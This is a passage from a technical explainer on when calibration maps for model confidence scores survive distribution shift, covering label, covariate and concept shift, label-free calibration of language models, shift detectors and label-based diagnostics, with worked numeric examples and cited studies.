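The proof holds however the developer obtains q, so it applies to retraining as well as to calibration maps. The developer could get q from temperature scaling, from a network retrained on source labels and target inputs, or from a larger model given the same question. More unlabelled data would not help, since the developer in the proof already knows the exact distribution of inputs and scores.

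Only information that would differ between targets A and B can help, such as a web search for current facts. The search system that Jiang and colleagues built in effect labels data automatically, with some mistakes. A second model trained before the facts changed gives the same output for both targets, so it cannot distinguish them.

Knowing the target's base rate solves only part of the problem, because a map that assigns that rate to every answer is calibrated but uninformative about which answers are correct. The base rate also has to come from target labels, another outside source or a further assumption.

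Afrin and Shihab simulated an extreme concept shift using scores from twelve language models that grade answers. They kept the distribution of scores the same but replaced the estimated chance of a right answer at each score with one minus that chance. A Platt map fitted on the source had an average Brier score of 0.314 on the target. Importance weighting gave 0.313 with estimated weights and 0.314 with exact weights. All three results were worse than the 0.25 that a constant prediction of 0.5 would have scored.

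### Accuracy estimates and prediction sets

Moreo shows that, for two classes, a perfect method for calibrating, estimating class shares or predicting accuracy would also solve the other two tasks, provided it works on any subset of the target data. For instance, applying a class-share estimator only to inputs with a given score gives the calibrated probability at that score. Without target labels or further assumptions, no perfect method can therefore exist for any of the three tasks, so a developer cannot avoid the problem by estimating target accuracy first and calibrating afterwards.

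A similar limit applies to prediction sets, which list several possible answers so that the right one is included with a chosen probability. *Conformal Calibration Transfer* (Doula, 2026) proves that a method without target labels that guarantees 90% coverage in every possible target must, in the worst case, list at least 90% of all options on average, or 3.6 options for a question with four. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for coverage within each class, two targets with identical observable data can need different cut-offs, so sets that are safe for both are larger than necessary for one.

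### Why label-free methods can still do well

Methods that use no target labels often improve calibration on benchmarks, which may seem to contradict the proof. Several rely on the observation that language models are often better calibrated before instruction training than after it. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) describes a method that chooses a temperature for the chat model by matching its probabilities to a base model's, using only questions on which the two models give the same answer. On MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, the method reduced GPT-4o's calibration error from 21.2% to 7.0%.

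But the two models often disagree. *SupportCal* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports median disagreement rates of 29% on MedMCQA and 47% on mathematical word problems. Its method also uses the questions on which the models disagree, but gives them less weight when base models assign the chat model's answer a low probability. Across twelve chat models, this lowered the average calibration error on MedMCQA from 6.65 percentage points with the agreement-only method to 5.07.

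Tan and colleagues use the base model's probabilities directly as the confidence in the chat model's answers. This lowered calibration error by an average of 42.9% compared with the best earlier methods that use no labels. These are the calibration errors for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| Test | Chat model's own probabilities | Base model's probabilities | Temperature fitted with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
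| TriviaQA | 0.173 | 0.031 | 0.023 |
| MMLU | 0.107 | 0.038 | 0.031 |
| WebQuestions | 0.383 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Natural Questions | 0.453 | 0.246 | 0.046 |
| SQuAD | 0.526 | 0.296 | 0.091 |

On TriviaQA and MMLU, the base model's probabilities worked almost as well as a temperature fitted with labels. On SQuAD they were also a large improvement, but confidence was still off by about 30 points on average. A developer without labels could not tell which case applied.

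These methods assume that the base model's probabilities match the chance of being right in the target, and they can work well when this is roughly true. The proof shows only that every method without target labels fails in some possible target. For example, if medical guidelines change and someone updates the MedMCQA answer key, the questions and both models stay the same, so the fitted temperature does too, however much the accuracy changes.

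### An assumption that makes repair possible

Some assumptions allow P(Y|X) to change and still let a developer work out the new probabilities. Lang and Liu (2025), in *Unsupervised optimal deep transfer learning for classification under general conditional shift*, assume that an input can become more or less common within each class, but by the same factor in every class:

P_target(x | y) = h(x) · P_source(x | y)

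Label shift is the special case in which h(x) is always 1. With correctness as Y and π as the target's base rate, Bayes' rule gives

odds_target(x) = [π / (1 − π)] · [h(x)·P_source(x | Y=1)] / [h(x)·P_source(x | Y=0)] = k · odds_source(x)

The unknown factor h(x) cancels. As under label shift, k is the new base-rate odds divided by the old ones, so only the new base rate is missing. Lang and Liu prove that labelled source data and unlabelled target data determine the new base rate under further conditions. Right and wrong answers must have different input distributions in the source, and both must occur in the target. Every candidate for h must also keep the probabilities within each class summing to 1.

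Suppose an assistant gives three kinds of answers, which are right 80%, 50% and 20% of the time in the source. They make up 25%, 50% and 25% of the source answers, so the base rate is 50%. In the target, their shares are 8%, 75% and 17%. Label shift alone cannot explain these changes. The second kind makes up half of both the right and the wrong answers in the source, so under label shift its share would stay at 50%.

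Under Lang and Liu's assumption, the corrected probabilities must average to the same base rate that the developer used to correct them. The only base rate strictly between 0 and 1 that meets this condition is 20%. At that rate, k is 0.25, the three probabilities become 50%, 20% and 6%, and their average is 0.08 × 0.50 + 0.75 × 0.20 + 0.17 × 0.06 = 0.20. The expectation-maximisation method for label shift gives the same value because it also solves for a base rate that equals the average of the corrected probabilities.

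But pure covariate shift fits the same data equally well. In that case, the three probabilities stay at 80%, 50% and 20%, and the base rate is 47%. The developer has to choose between leaving 0.8 unchanged and lowering it to 0.5, and neither the source labels nor the unlabelled target data can show which is correct. Doula makes the general point that methods based on covariate shift or similar conditions only replace one assumption with another.

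Unlabelled data do not determine the shift under the slightly weaker assumption of factorizable joint shift, which combines label and covariate shift. The constant that multiplies the odds no longer has to match the change in the base rate, so every positive constant fits these data, as Tasche notes in *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026). *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (2022) concluded that determining such a shift fully requires target labels or additional assumptions.

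*Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) instead assumes that only the labels and a few input features shift, while the distribution of the remaining features given the labels and those few features stays the same. Under a further independence condition, unlabelled data are enough to determine the target distribution. If all features can shift, they are no longer enough.

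None of this makes an assumption true. Under general conditional shift, for example, the odds that an answer is correct are multiplied by the same constant for every answer. When India overtook China in population, one answer became right and another became wrong, and no single constant can produce both changes.

### When the map survives, and what labels cannot restore

A concept shift can leave a calibration map valid if the changes average out at each score. Suppose half of the answers with a score of 0.8 are about medicine and half are about law. In the source, the medical answers are right 90% of the time and the legal ones 70%. In the target, these figures are reversed. The share of right answers at this score is still 80%, so the map remains valid. Separate maps for medicine and law would protect against a change in the mixture, but here each would be off by 20 points. Unlabelled data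 cannot show whether changes cancel in this way.

When a map fails, a developer with enough target labels can fit a new one. But a new map cannot restore a score's lost ability to separate right answers from wrong ones, so the developer then needs a better score. If right and wrong answers have the same distribution of scores in the target, the correct map gives every answer the same confidence, the target's base rate of right answers. These confidences are perfectly calibrated but have an AUROC of 0.5.

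The score still contains useful information if its relation to correctness has reversed. In the earlier example with scores of 1/4 and 3/4, the correct map for the reversed target is the decreasing function g(s) = 1 − s, which raises the AUROC from 0.25 to 0.75.

Ordinary temperature scaling cannot produce this map, because dividing by a positive temperature never reverses the order of the scores. Its best option is a very high temperature, which moves both scores to almost 0.5. The calibration error is then close to zero, but the Brier score is about 0.25, compared with 0.1875 for the correct map. Isotonic regression also gives 0.5 for both scores, since it fits only non-decreasing functions. Platt scaling produces the correct map with a = −1 and b = 0, but only if the software allows a negative a. Before refitting a map on target labels, a developer should therefore check whether accuracy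 falls as the score rises.

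## What can be learned about the shift before any target labels arrive?

Unlabelled target data can show that the inputs or scores have changed, and whether the source contains inputs like the new ones. They can sometimes rule out label shift. But they can't show whether the old calibration map still works, and to judge that without labels, a developer has to know something about how the questions, answers and grades are produced.

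### Detecting a change

The simplest check compares source and target scores. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does this by finding the score at which the cumulative shares of source and target answers differ most, then calculating how often a gap that large would occur by chance. In the earlier threshold example with a source base rate of 50%, 55% of source answers and 40% of target answers score above the threshold. With 100 answers from each setting, this 15-point gap has a standard error of about 7 points, so it is only just detectable.

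Comparing scores misses any change among inputs that share a score. A developer can look for such changes by training a classifier to distinguish source inputs from target inputs, the same kind used to estimate importance weights. The developer trains it on half of the inputs from each setting and tests it on the other half. If the inputs in the two settings are alike, its accuracy will be about 50% when the test set has equal numbers from each, and a binomial test shows whether the accuracy is higher than chance would explain.

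Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared such tests on two image collections, MNIST and CIFAR-10. They added noise, rotated images, removed part of one class and made other changes. The best method overall took the class probabilities from an ordinary image classifier and ran a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each, with a stricter cut-off to allow for the number of tests. The table gives the share of shifts that each method detected:

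| Target images | Tests on class probabilities | Source-or-target classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 1% |
| 100 | 47% | 21% |
| 1,000 | 70% | 51% |
| 10,000 | 79% | 67% |

Removing images of one class, a label shift when Y is the class, was among the hardest changes to detect. The tests on class probabilities detected it 7% of the time with 100 images and 70% with 10,000. Finding no shift in a small sample is therefore weak evidence that nothing has changed.

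*SHIFT-JEV* (2026) describes a monitor that applies similar tests to language models that choose between options. The monitor runs a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on a moving window of recent decisions and compares the mix of the last 50 predicted labels with the usual mix. It also measures how far each input lies from known source inputs in the model's internal representation. Simulations set the alarm levels so that at most 5% of streams without a shift trigger an alarm.

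### Checking overlap

The source-or-target classifier can also show where the source has too little data. If it is trained on equal numbers of source and target inputs and correctly gives an input a 99% probability of coming from the target, that input is 99 times as common in the target as in the source, so few source labels will exist for such inputs. If the classifier separates held-out source and target inputs almost perfectly, the two settings hardly overlap in the features it uses.

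Afrin and Shihab trained classifiers to distinguish the texts of one task from those of another by their words and word pairs. The median AUROC was 1.0, and they concluded that the tasks had no usable overlap in this representation. That is plausible for tasks as different as arithmetic and summarization, but they trained each classifier on only 24 source and 16 target texts and did not use cross-fitting, which scores each text with a classifier trained on other texts. With so many word features and so few texts, a classifier scored on its own training texts can separate even two random halves of one dataset.

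AUROC depends only on ranking, which helps explain why the importance weights were nearly equal despite the perfect separation. A classifier might give every target text a 0.41 probability of being a target text and every source text 0.39. Its AUROC would be 1.0, but every source text would get the same weight.

Perfect separation can also come from a feature that has no effect on correctness. Suppose a company starts adding a line with the software version to every prompt. A classifier can then separate old prompts from new ones without error, so strictly speaking there is no overlap. The developer can restore overlap by hiding that line from the classifier, but this assumes that the line doesn't change the chance of a right answer, which unlabelled data can't confirm.

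### Harmless alarms and undetected failures

A detected shift may be harmless. In one of Rabanser and colleagues' experiments, the source images showed household objects from one side and the target images showed them from the other. The tests detected the difference, but the classifier was as accurate as before. The tests also detected a harmless difference between the official training and test images of MNIST, whose sixes lean at slightly different angles.

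Missing a harmful shift is more serious than raising a false alarm. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor for models that classify rows of a table after reading labelled examples. The monitor briefly retrains the model's output layers to contradict the model's own predictions on a new batch while staying correct on some labelled source examples. If this is unusually easy, it raises an alarm. Under pure concept shift, where only the relation between inputs and labels changes, accuracy fell by 52 to 98 percentage points, but on nine of ten datasets detection stayed within 0.03 of its level without any shift. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) reports the same limit for risk models, where pure concept shift produced exactly zero change in every label-free measure.

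Nguyen and colleagues' monitor detected changes in the class proportions. These changes barely affected accuracy, but they can still make a calibration map wrong.

To reduce false alarms, they also required the model's confidence to have fallen before the monitor raised an alarm. On shifts that did not harm accuracy, the share of cases with no alarm rose from 50% to 83%, while detection of harmful shifts fell only from 80% to 77%. But lower confidence does not always mean lower accuracy. On data from a bank's marketing campaign, confidence fell sharply under a harmless shift, and the combined monitor raised no alarm in only 23% of cases.

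### Two explanations for the same scores

Even a precisely measured change in the scores leaves the developer with a choice of explanations. In the threshold example, 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones score above the threshold in the source. With a source base rate of 50%, answers above the threshold are right 73% of the time and those below it 22% of the time. In the target, 40% of all answers score above the threshold. Here are two ways in which 1,000 target answers could produce that figure:

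| | Right, above | Wrong, above | Right, below | Wrong, below | Base rate | Accuracy above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label shift | 160 | 240 | 40 | 560 | 20% | 40% |
| Unchanged reliability curve | 291 | 109 | 133 | 467 | 42% | 73% |

In the first row, the shares of right and wrong answers that pass the threshold stay the same, which gives the base rate of 20% found earlier. In the second row, the accuracy above and below the threshold stays the same, so the base rate is 0.4 × 0.727 + 0.6 × 0.222 = 0.42. The second case would happen under a covariate shift that left the mix of inputs at each score unchanged.

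In both cases, the developer sees 400 answers above the threshold and 600 below it. A million more unlabelled answers would measure the 40% more precisely but would still be consistent with both rows. If label shift has occurred and the developer keeps the old map, its values above the threshold are 33 points too high. If the curve has not changed and the developer applies the label-shift correction, the corrected values there are 33 points too low. Concept shift could produce other figures.

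*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this result. Even if the developer knows the exact joint distribution of inputs and labels in the source and the exact distribution of inputs in the target, a method that has to work for every classifier can determine target accuracy only if the assumptions about the shift leave a single possible P(Y|X) in the target.

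In one example, the inputs in each of two classes follow a bell curve, and the target inputs follow a mixture of the same two curves in different proportions. This could be label shift, where the class shares changed, or covariate shift, where the inputs changed but each input kept its class probabilities. Both produce exactly the same distribution of target inputs, so a method that estimates the classifier's error correctly under one assumption will be wrong under the other.

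They state that the two error rates differ for every classifier, which is slightly too strong. If the source classes are equally common and the classifier's boundary is halfway between the two curves, the error rates are equal by symmetry. Even then, the correct class probabilities differ at every input, so choosing the right calibration map would still require knowing which shift had occurred.

### Accuracy estimates depend on the same choice

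Methods that estimate target accuracy from confidence also rely on an assumption, even when it is unstated. Garg and colleagues propose average thresholded confidence, which sets a confidence threshold so that the share of source inputs above it equals the source accuracy. The share of target inputs above that threshold is the estimate of target accuracy. If a model is right on 80% of source inputs, the method picks the threshold that 80% of source inputs exceed. If 65% of target inputs exceed it, the estimate is 65%.

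The method's estimates were off by an average of only 0.8 percentage points on new versions of the ImageNet photo collection, but they were much worse when the target contained subtypes of a class that were missing from the source. The table compares the method with a simpler one, which uses average confidence as the estimate, on four sets of ImageNet classes. All figures are average errors in percentage points after temperature scaling on the source.

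| Set of classes | Average confidence, same subtypes | Average confidence, new subtypes | Thresholded confidence, same subtypes | Thresholded confidence, new subtypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | 10.9 | 21.6 | 4.2 | 6.6 |
| Entity-30 | 14.3 | 26.3 | 7.6 | 10.6 |
| Living-17 | 10.5 | 26.1 | 4.2 | 11.4 |
| Nonliving-26 | 16.1 | 29.9 | 10.3 | 18.3 |

Calibration error is at least as large as the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so the temperature fitted on the source left an average calibration error of at least 22 to 30 points on the new subtypes. Thresholded confidence estimated accuracy better in every column, but without target labels a developer can't tell whether its error is closer to 1 point or to 18.

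### What unlabelled data can rule out

Unlabelled target data can rule out label shift as the only change. Under label shift, the target distribution must be a mixture of the source distributions for each label, as Garg and colleagues set out in their 2020 paper. In the threshold example, the share of target answers above the threshold would be 30% if all answers were wrong and 80% if all were right, so it must lie between those values. If 90% of a large sample scored above the threshold, label shift alone could not be the cause.

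Dividing the scores into more bins makes the test stricter, because a single unknown, the new base rate, has to explain the share of answers in every bin. The developer can estimate the new base rate, calculate how many answers to expect in each bin and compare these numbers with the actual ones. The earlier example with three kinds of answers, where the share of the middle kind rose from 50% to 75%, fails this test.

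Passing the test doesn't confirm label shift. In the bell-curve example, the target is an exact mixture of the two source classes, so it passes even if the true cause is covariate shift.

Covariate shift is harder to rule out. If the source and target overlap, any set of unlabelled target inputs is consistent with it, because the developer can always combine those inputs with the source's P(Y|X). *Semi-Generative Modelling* (2018) calls covariate shift an untestable assumption and adds that it carries implicit assumptions about causes.

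The conclusion a developer can draw from a change in the inputs therefore depends on the type of shift they assume. *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026) points out that if P(X|Y) is fixed, any change in the inputs implies a change in the base rate. Under covariate shift, however, the inputs can change while the base rate stays the same.

### Using causes to choose an assumption

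Knowing what causes what can make one assumption more plausible than another. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) starts from the principle that the process turning a cause into an effect does not depend on how common each cause is, so a change in how common the causes are is no reason to expect the process to change.

- If X causes Y, this favours covariate shift. P(X) can change while P(Y|X), the process, stays the same.
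- If Y causes X, it favours label shift. P(Y) can change while P(X|Y) stays the same.

Their example of the second case is a handwritten digit. A person intends to write a 7, and the intention produces the image. If people write more sevens, each digit should still look the same. A classifier that reads the digit predicts the cause from its effect. *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019), which looks back at this work, notes that many machine-learning classifiers solve problems of this kind.

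The causal direction also affects what we can learn from unlabelled inputs. If X causes Y, the principle implies that P(X) contains no information about P(Y|X), so more unlabelled inputs can't improve an estimate of P(Y|X). If Y causes X, they can help, for example when the new base rate can be estimated from unlabelled scores. Schölkopf and colleagues assume that no hidden factor influences both X and Y.

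Van Amsterdam applies this idea to medicine, where doctors call the composition of a patient group its case mix. The framework defines a shift in case mix as a change in the distribution of the cause:

| Direction | Medical example | What changes | What stays the same | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input causes outcome | Predicting survival from age | P(X) | P(Y\|X) | Stable calibration, changed AUROC |
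| Outcome causes input | Diagnosing pneumonia from temperature | P(Y) | P(X\|Y) | Changed calibration, stable AUROC |
| A third factor causes both | Diagnosing lung cancer from yellow fingers | The third factor | Neither | No stability expected |

In the last row, the hidden factor is smoking. Yellow fingers and cancer don't cause each other, so if smoking becomes more or less common, both conditional distributions can change.

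The simulation compares patients at a screening programme, a general practice and a hospital. In the diagnosis case, 20%, 33% and 50% of patients have the disease. In all three places, test results follow a bell curve centred on 1 for sick patients and on 0 for healthy ones, so AUROC is about 0.76 in each. But a result of 0.5, which is equally likely in sick and healthy patients, means a 20% chance of disease at screening and a 50% chance in the hospital. For hospital patients with that result, a model fitted at screening would underestimate the chance of disease by 30 percentage points.

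In the prognosis case, the input determines each patient's risk in the same way everywhere, and only the distribution of risks changes. The model stays calibrated, but its AUROC falls from about 0.70 at screening to about 0.61 in the hospital, where patients' risks differ less relative to the average. Calibration holds here because of how the case is set up. As explained earlier, it may not hold for a map that is right only on average at each score.

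The evidence from real models is limited. For the cardiovascular models mentioned earlier, van Amsterdam measured the change in AUROC in later tests, divided by the original AUROC's distance from 0.5. A fall from 0.80 to 0.74, for example, counts as −0.2. Consistent with the framework, this change varied more for prognostic models than for diagnostic ones. Its variance was about 8.2 times larger, with a 95% interval from 3.4 to 15.1.

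However, only 16 of the 1,170 tests concerned diagnostic models, and there were only 11 such models. The statistical test also assumes that results are independent, but many come from repeated tests of the same model. Van Amsterdam acknowledges that in other reviews, the sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic models varied with how common the disease was, which pure label shift would not cause. The data also lack calibration measurements, so they can't be used to test the claim that matters most for calibration maps.

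### Does the answer cause its correctness?

*Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* (Jin, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) applies the causal principle to language data. When people produce one item from another, the item that came first is typically the cause. In question answering, either the question or the answer can come first. For the SQuAD dataset, annotators started from a passage and wrote questions about it, so the answer came before the question. For Natural Questions, people had already typed the questions into a search engine, and annotators then found the answers.

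They classify the task of producing an answer, while a calibration map predicts whether an existing answer is right, so extending their rule to correctness is an inference. The input X contains the question and the model's answer. A grader then compares that answer with the facts or an answer key to produce the correctness label Y, so Y follows from X. This holds for both SQuAD and Natural Questions, because grading comes last in each. If users start to ask different questions but the facts and the grading stay the same, covariate shift is therefore the natural first assumption.

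That assumption fails if something hidden affects both the questions and the grades. For example, after an election, more people ask who the prime minister is and the old answer becomes wrong, so P(X) and P(Y|X) change together.

Even when covariate shift holds for the full input, the score and correctness can behave as if a third factor caused both. Difficulty is one candidate, since a hard question can lower both the model's confidence and its chance of being right. Michael and colleagues cite earlier findings that difficulty affects people's accuracy more directly than their confidence, so overconfidence grows as tasks get harder. If the same is true of a language model, harder questions will lower the reliability curve.

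For example, a model might be right on 90% of easy questions and 40% of hard ones, and give a high confidence score to 80% of the easy questions and 50% of the hard ones. Within each difficulty level, the score is unrelated to correctness. Hard questions make up half of the source data and 80% of the target data.

| | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 65% | 50% |
| Answers with a high score | 65% | 56% |
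| Right answers that have a high score | 71% | 61% |
| Wrong answers that have a high score | 54% | 51% |
| Accuracy at the high score | 71% | 54% |

Neither assumption about the scores holds. The old map gives 71% at the high score, which is 17 points too high. The label-shift method does much worse. It attributes the fall in the share of high scores from 65% to 56% entirely to a change in the base rate, so it estimates a base rate of 10% and lowers the probability at the high score to 13%. Importance weights based on difficulty would give the correct 54% if the developer can recognise hard questions from the input.

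Ranking can also change when questions get harder. In this example, AUROC falls from 0.58 to 0.55. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026) reports an AUROC of about 0.5 in biomedical question answering under an extreme shift in difficulty. Label shift in correctness would have left AUROC unchanged. Across Afrin and Shihab's transfers between tasks, AUROC moved up or down by an average of 0.117, but each test set had only 24 answers, and chance alone would produce changes of about that size.

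Label shift in correctness is most plausible when something selects answers by whether they are right, as the hidden test run does when it discards half of the failing code patches. If the team switches that test run off, the odds of a right answer halve at every score. The developer can also predict how the distribution of scores will change. With the shares from the threshold example and a source base rate of 50%, the new base rate would be 33%, and 47% of patches should score above the threshold. If 60% score above it instead, something besides the test run has changed.

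## What do a few target labels reveal about the kind of shift?

A few dozen target labels can distinguish between kinds of shift that even a million unlabelled answers can't. In the threshold example, answers above the threshold are right 40% of the time if label shift has occurred and 73% of the time if the reliability curve hasn't changed. If a developer grades 25 of these answers, the measured accuracy has a standard error of about 10 points, so a 33-point difference will usually be detectable. Detecting smaller differences takes more labels, and different kinds of shift can have similar effects, so it helps to test the possible explanations in a fixed order.

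### Does the map still fit?

The first test compares the target reliability curve with the map's output, g(s). The developer grades n target answers that all have score s and checks how close the share of right answers is to g(s). If the true share is r, the standard error of the measured share is √(r(1−r)/n). With 100 labels and a true share of 50%, the standard error is 0.05, so the 95% interval extends about 10 percentage points either way. Repeating this at ten scores takes 1,000 labels.

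The developer needs about 50 labels at a given score to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20-point gap between the map's output and actual accuracy, with a 5% false-alarm rate. A 10-point gap takes about 200 labels, and a 5-point gap about 800. With 200 labels in total, it is therefore better to check two well-separated scores than twenty. Comparing the map's average output with overall accuracy takes even fewer labels, but it misses errors that cancel out because the map is too high at some scores and too low at others.

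The developer can choose which scores to check, but must pick answers at random within each score. Suppose the developer mainly grades answers that users complained about, and users complain about a fixed share of wrong answers, whatever the score. The odds of a right answer among the graded answers then fall by the same factor at every score, which looks exactly like label shift.

A gap can also exist before the shift, for example if temperature scaling never fitted the source curve at that score. Checking the map on fresh source answers reveals this.

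### Which correction closes the gap?

Under label shift, adding one constant to the map's log-odds corrects the map at every score. The developer estimates this constant by fitting it to the target labels while keeping the old log-odds fixed. *Validation and Recalibration of Two Multivariable Prognostic Models for Survival and Independence*, a study of stroke patients, describes this method for cases where researchers suspect a change in the outcome rate.

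The next step is to test whether a more flexible map fits the same labels significantly better. *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression* sets out a procedure for medical models that uses likelihood-ratio tests to compare four options: no update, a new constant, a new constant and slope, and a full refit. The procedure also limits the overall rate of false alarms.

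With few labels, a constant can pass this test even if label shift has not occurred. In the earlier example with easy and hard questions, only the share of hard questions changed, and accuracy fell from 71% to 54% at the high score and from 54% to 45% at the low one. The best single constant gives accuracies of 58% and 40%, and the developer would need about 600 labels at each score to detect the error.

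Another check needs far fewer labels and compares two estimates of the new base rate. In this example, the estimate from unlabelled scores, which assumes label shift, is 10%, while grading 25 random target answers would give about 50%, with a standard error of 10 points. If there are enough unlabelled answers to make the first estimate precise, the disagreement rules out label shift.

AUROC provides a further check for label shift, which leaves AUROC unchanged. But with 50 right and 50 wrong answers and an AUROC of 0.75, the standard error is about 0.05, so this check can detect only large changes.

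If a constant doesn't close the gap, the developer can reweight the source answers to match the target inputs and recalculate the source curve. For the short and long questions, this lowers the prediction at a score of 0.8 from 80% to 60%. If 60 of 100 labeled target answers at that score are correct, covariate shift can account for the gap, but some concept shift is still possible. The reweighted source data are only as precise as 429 unweighted labels, and with the error from both samples, the 95% interval for the remaining gap is about 11 points either way. If reweighting fails, that doesn't prove concept shift, because the weights may lack a relevant feature or the source and target inputs may overlap too little.

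If the source data record which group each example belongs to, the developer can combine the groups' source curves using each group's share of the target data, as with the homework assistant. If the combined curve matches the target labels, that suggests subpopulation shift. When checking English and Portuguese separately, the developer should compare each with its own source curve, because the map was already wrong for both before the shift.

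Splitting the labels by group can also hide a real gap. If 100 labels cover four groups equally, each group's accuracy has a standard error of about 10 points, so the gap may no longer be significant. If the group curves are combined first, one comparison can use all the labels.

### Testing the same inputs

To test for concept shift in a language model's answers, the developer can regrade 100 source answers using the target's facts and rules. The inputs are identical, so a different mix of questions can't explain a change in the grades.

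Suppose that, out of 100 answers, 12 go from right to wrong and 2 from wrong to right. Accuracy has then fallen by 10 points, with a standard error of 3.6 points. Comparing two separate samples of 100 answers would give a standard error of about 7 points. The developer should also regrade some answers under the old rules, because inconsistent graders can change some grades even if the rules and facts stay the same.

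Label shift can also produce a gap if the developer instead matches new answers to similar old ones. That gap is the same size in log-odds at every input, which is one reason to test for a single constant first. A missing feature, such as the user's country in the question about the legal drinking age, can also look like concept shift.

| Kind of shift | What closes the gap | Accuracy at matched inputs | AUROC | What else can look like this |
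|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label shift | One constant in log-odds | Changes by that constant, unless the input determines correctness | Unchanged | Biased choice of answers to grade; other shifts when labels are few |
| Covariate shift with overlap | Reweighting the source by input | Unchanged | Usually changes | Changes in P(Y\|X) that cancel out |
| Subpopulation shift with recorded groups | Source group curves with new shares | Unchanged within each group | Usually changes | Changes within groups that are too small to detect |
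| Concept shift | Usually none of these | Changes | Can rise, fall or stay the same | A feature missing from the input; inconsistent grading |

Van Amsterdam argues that if both calibration and AUROC stay stable, the settings barely differ, so stable performance is little evidence that a model is robust. This warning is useful but not a strict rule, because Van Amsterdam also notes that changes in the mix of inputs can cancel out and leave AUROC the same.

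### Splitting a change in loss into its causes

Several kinds of shift often occur together. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, estimate how much each contributes to an increase in a model's average loss. They compare source and target on the inputs that both contain, using a shared distribution that gives each input a weight proportional to

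P_source(x)·P_target(x) / (P_source(x) + P_target(x))

This weight is large only where the input is common in both settings. To estimate it, they train a source-or-target classifier. With equal numbers from each setting, each source example gets a weight equal to its predicted probability of coming from the target, and each target example gets its predicted probability of coming from the source. The change in loss is then the sum of three differences:

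- **Harder familiar inputs:** the source loss on shared inputs minus the source loss overall.
- **Changed P(Y|X):** the target loss on shared inputs minus the source loss on shared inputs.
- **Unfamiliar inputs:** the target loss overall minus the target loss on shared inputs.

Cai and colleagues tested this on census data with shifts they had constructed. They trained a model on West Virginia data to predict employment without using education, then applied it in Maryland, where people tend to be more educated. Accuracy was 70% in West Virginia and 61% in Maryland, and the method attributed much of the drop to a change in P(Y|X). When they retrained the model on West Virginia data with education included, its accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%, so the apparent concept shift came largely from a missing feature.

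In another test, they trained a model only on people aged 25 or under and used it on the general population. The method attributed most of the loss to unfamiliar inputs, and training on people of all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. When the training data also included older people but overrepresented young people, familiar but harder inputs accounted for more of the loss, and reweighting the existing data raised accuracy from 69% to 80%.

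The result depends on how the developer represents the input. Cai and colleagues examined a neural network for satellite images that was trained to make its internal features look alike in source and target. This training reduced the loss from changed features but increased the loss from a changed relation between features and labels. The network did no better on the target than an ordinarily trained one.

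Loss is not the same as calibration. If a map is correct in the source and outputs g, a change in the reliability curve at that score changes the Brier score by

(1 − 2g)·(r_target − r_source)

If the map g assigns a confidence of 0.2 and the true share of right answers falls from 20% to zero, the Brier score improves by 0.12, even though the map is now 20 points too high. To apply the method to calibration, the developer can replace the loss with the signed error Y − g(S) and analyse answers that share the same score S. If the map is correct in the source, the average signed error there is zero. In the target, the average signed error equals the calibration gap.

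For example, suppose the questions with a score of 0.8 are either short or long, the share of long ones rises from 25% to 75%, and accuracy on the long ones falls from 50% to 40%. Accuracy in the target is then 52.5%, which is 27.5 points below the map's 80%. The shared distribution is half short and half long. Moving from the source mix to the shared mix lowers accuracy by 10 points, from 80% to 70%. The change in P(Y|X) lowers it by another 5 points, to 65%, and moving to the target mix lowers it by the remaining 12.5 points, to 52.5%.

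This division is partly a matter of convention, since the change in P(Y|X) would account for 7.5 points instead of 5 if we measured it on the target's own mix. Cai and colleagues likewise call the split between the two input terms somewhat arbitrary.

They also allow the score to replace the input in the formula. The middle difference then measures the effect of a change in the reliability curve, but can't show whether covariate or concept shift caused the change.

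### Which answers and features are affected?

An average can hide a large change in a small group. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) presents SHIFT, a method that looks for such groups without a predefined list. The user chooses a minimum group size and the smallest increase in loss that matters. SHIFT uses part of the data to find a group whose loss appears to have risen, then tests that group on the rest. It runs separate tests for changes in P(X) and P(Y|X). If it finds a harmful change, it tests whether a shift in only a few variables could explain that change.

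In simulations with 8,000 labeled examples from each setting, SHIFT detected a change in P(Y|X) within a subgroup only 56% of the time, compared with 26% for the better of two older tests. For a change in P(X), the rates were 94% and 46%.

Singh and colleagues also studied a model that predicts unplanned hospital readmissions. They moved it from an academic hospital to a safety-net hospital, which serves many patients with low incomes or no insurance. Accuracy fell by 6.1% on average but by 15.4% in a group that made up 41.8% of the target patients. SHIFT identified the number of emergency visits as the leading explanation for changes in both P(X) and P(Y|X). The researchers then found that the two hospitals extracted this number from their records differently. After they corrected the difference, the test no longer found a significant loss from covariate shift.

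SHIFT lists a variable as a possible explanation when its test fails to reject that explanation. With little data, it may therefore list many irrelevant variables, which someone then has to investigate. To use SHIFT for calibration, a developer could replace the loss with g(S) − Y to search for overconfidence, or with Y − g(S) to search for underconfidence.

SGShift looks for the features behind a concept shift. Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2026), in *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution*, keep the source model fixed and add a correction fitted to target labels. For right and wrong answers, the corrected model is

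logit P_target(Y=1 | x) = source log-odds + Σⱼ δⱼ·φⱼ(x)

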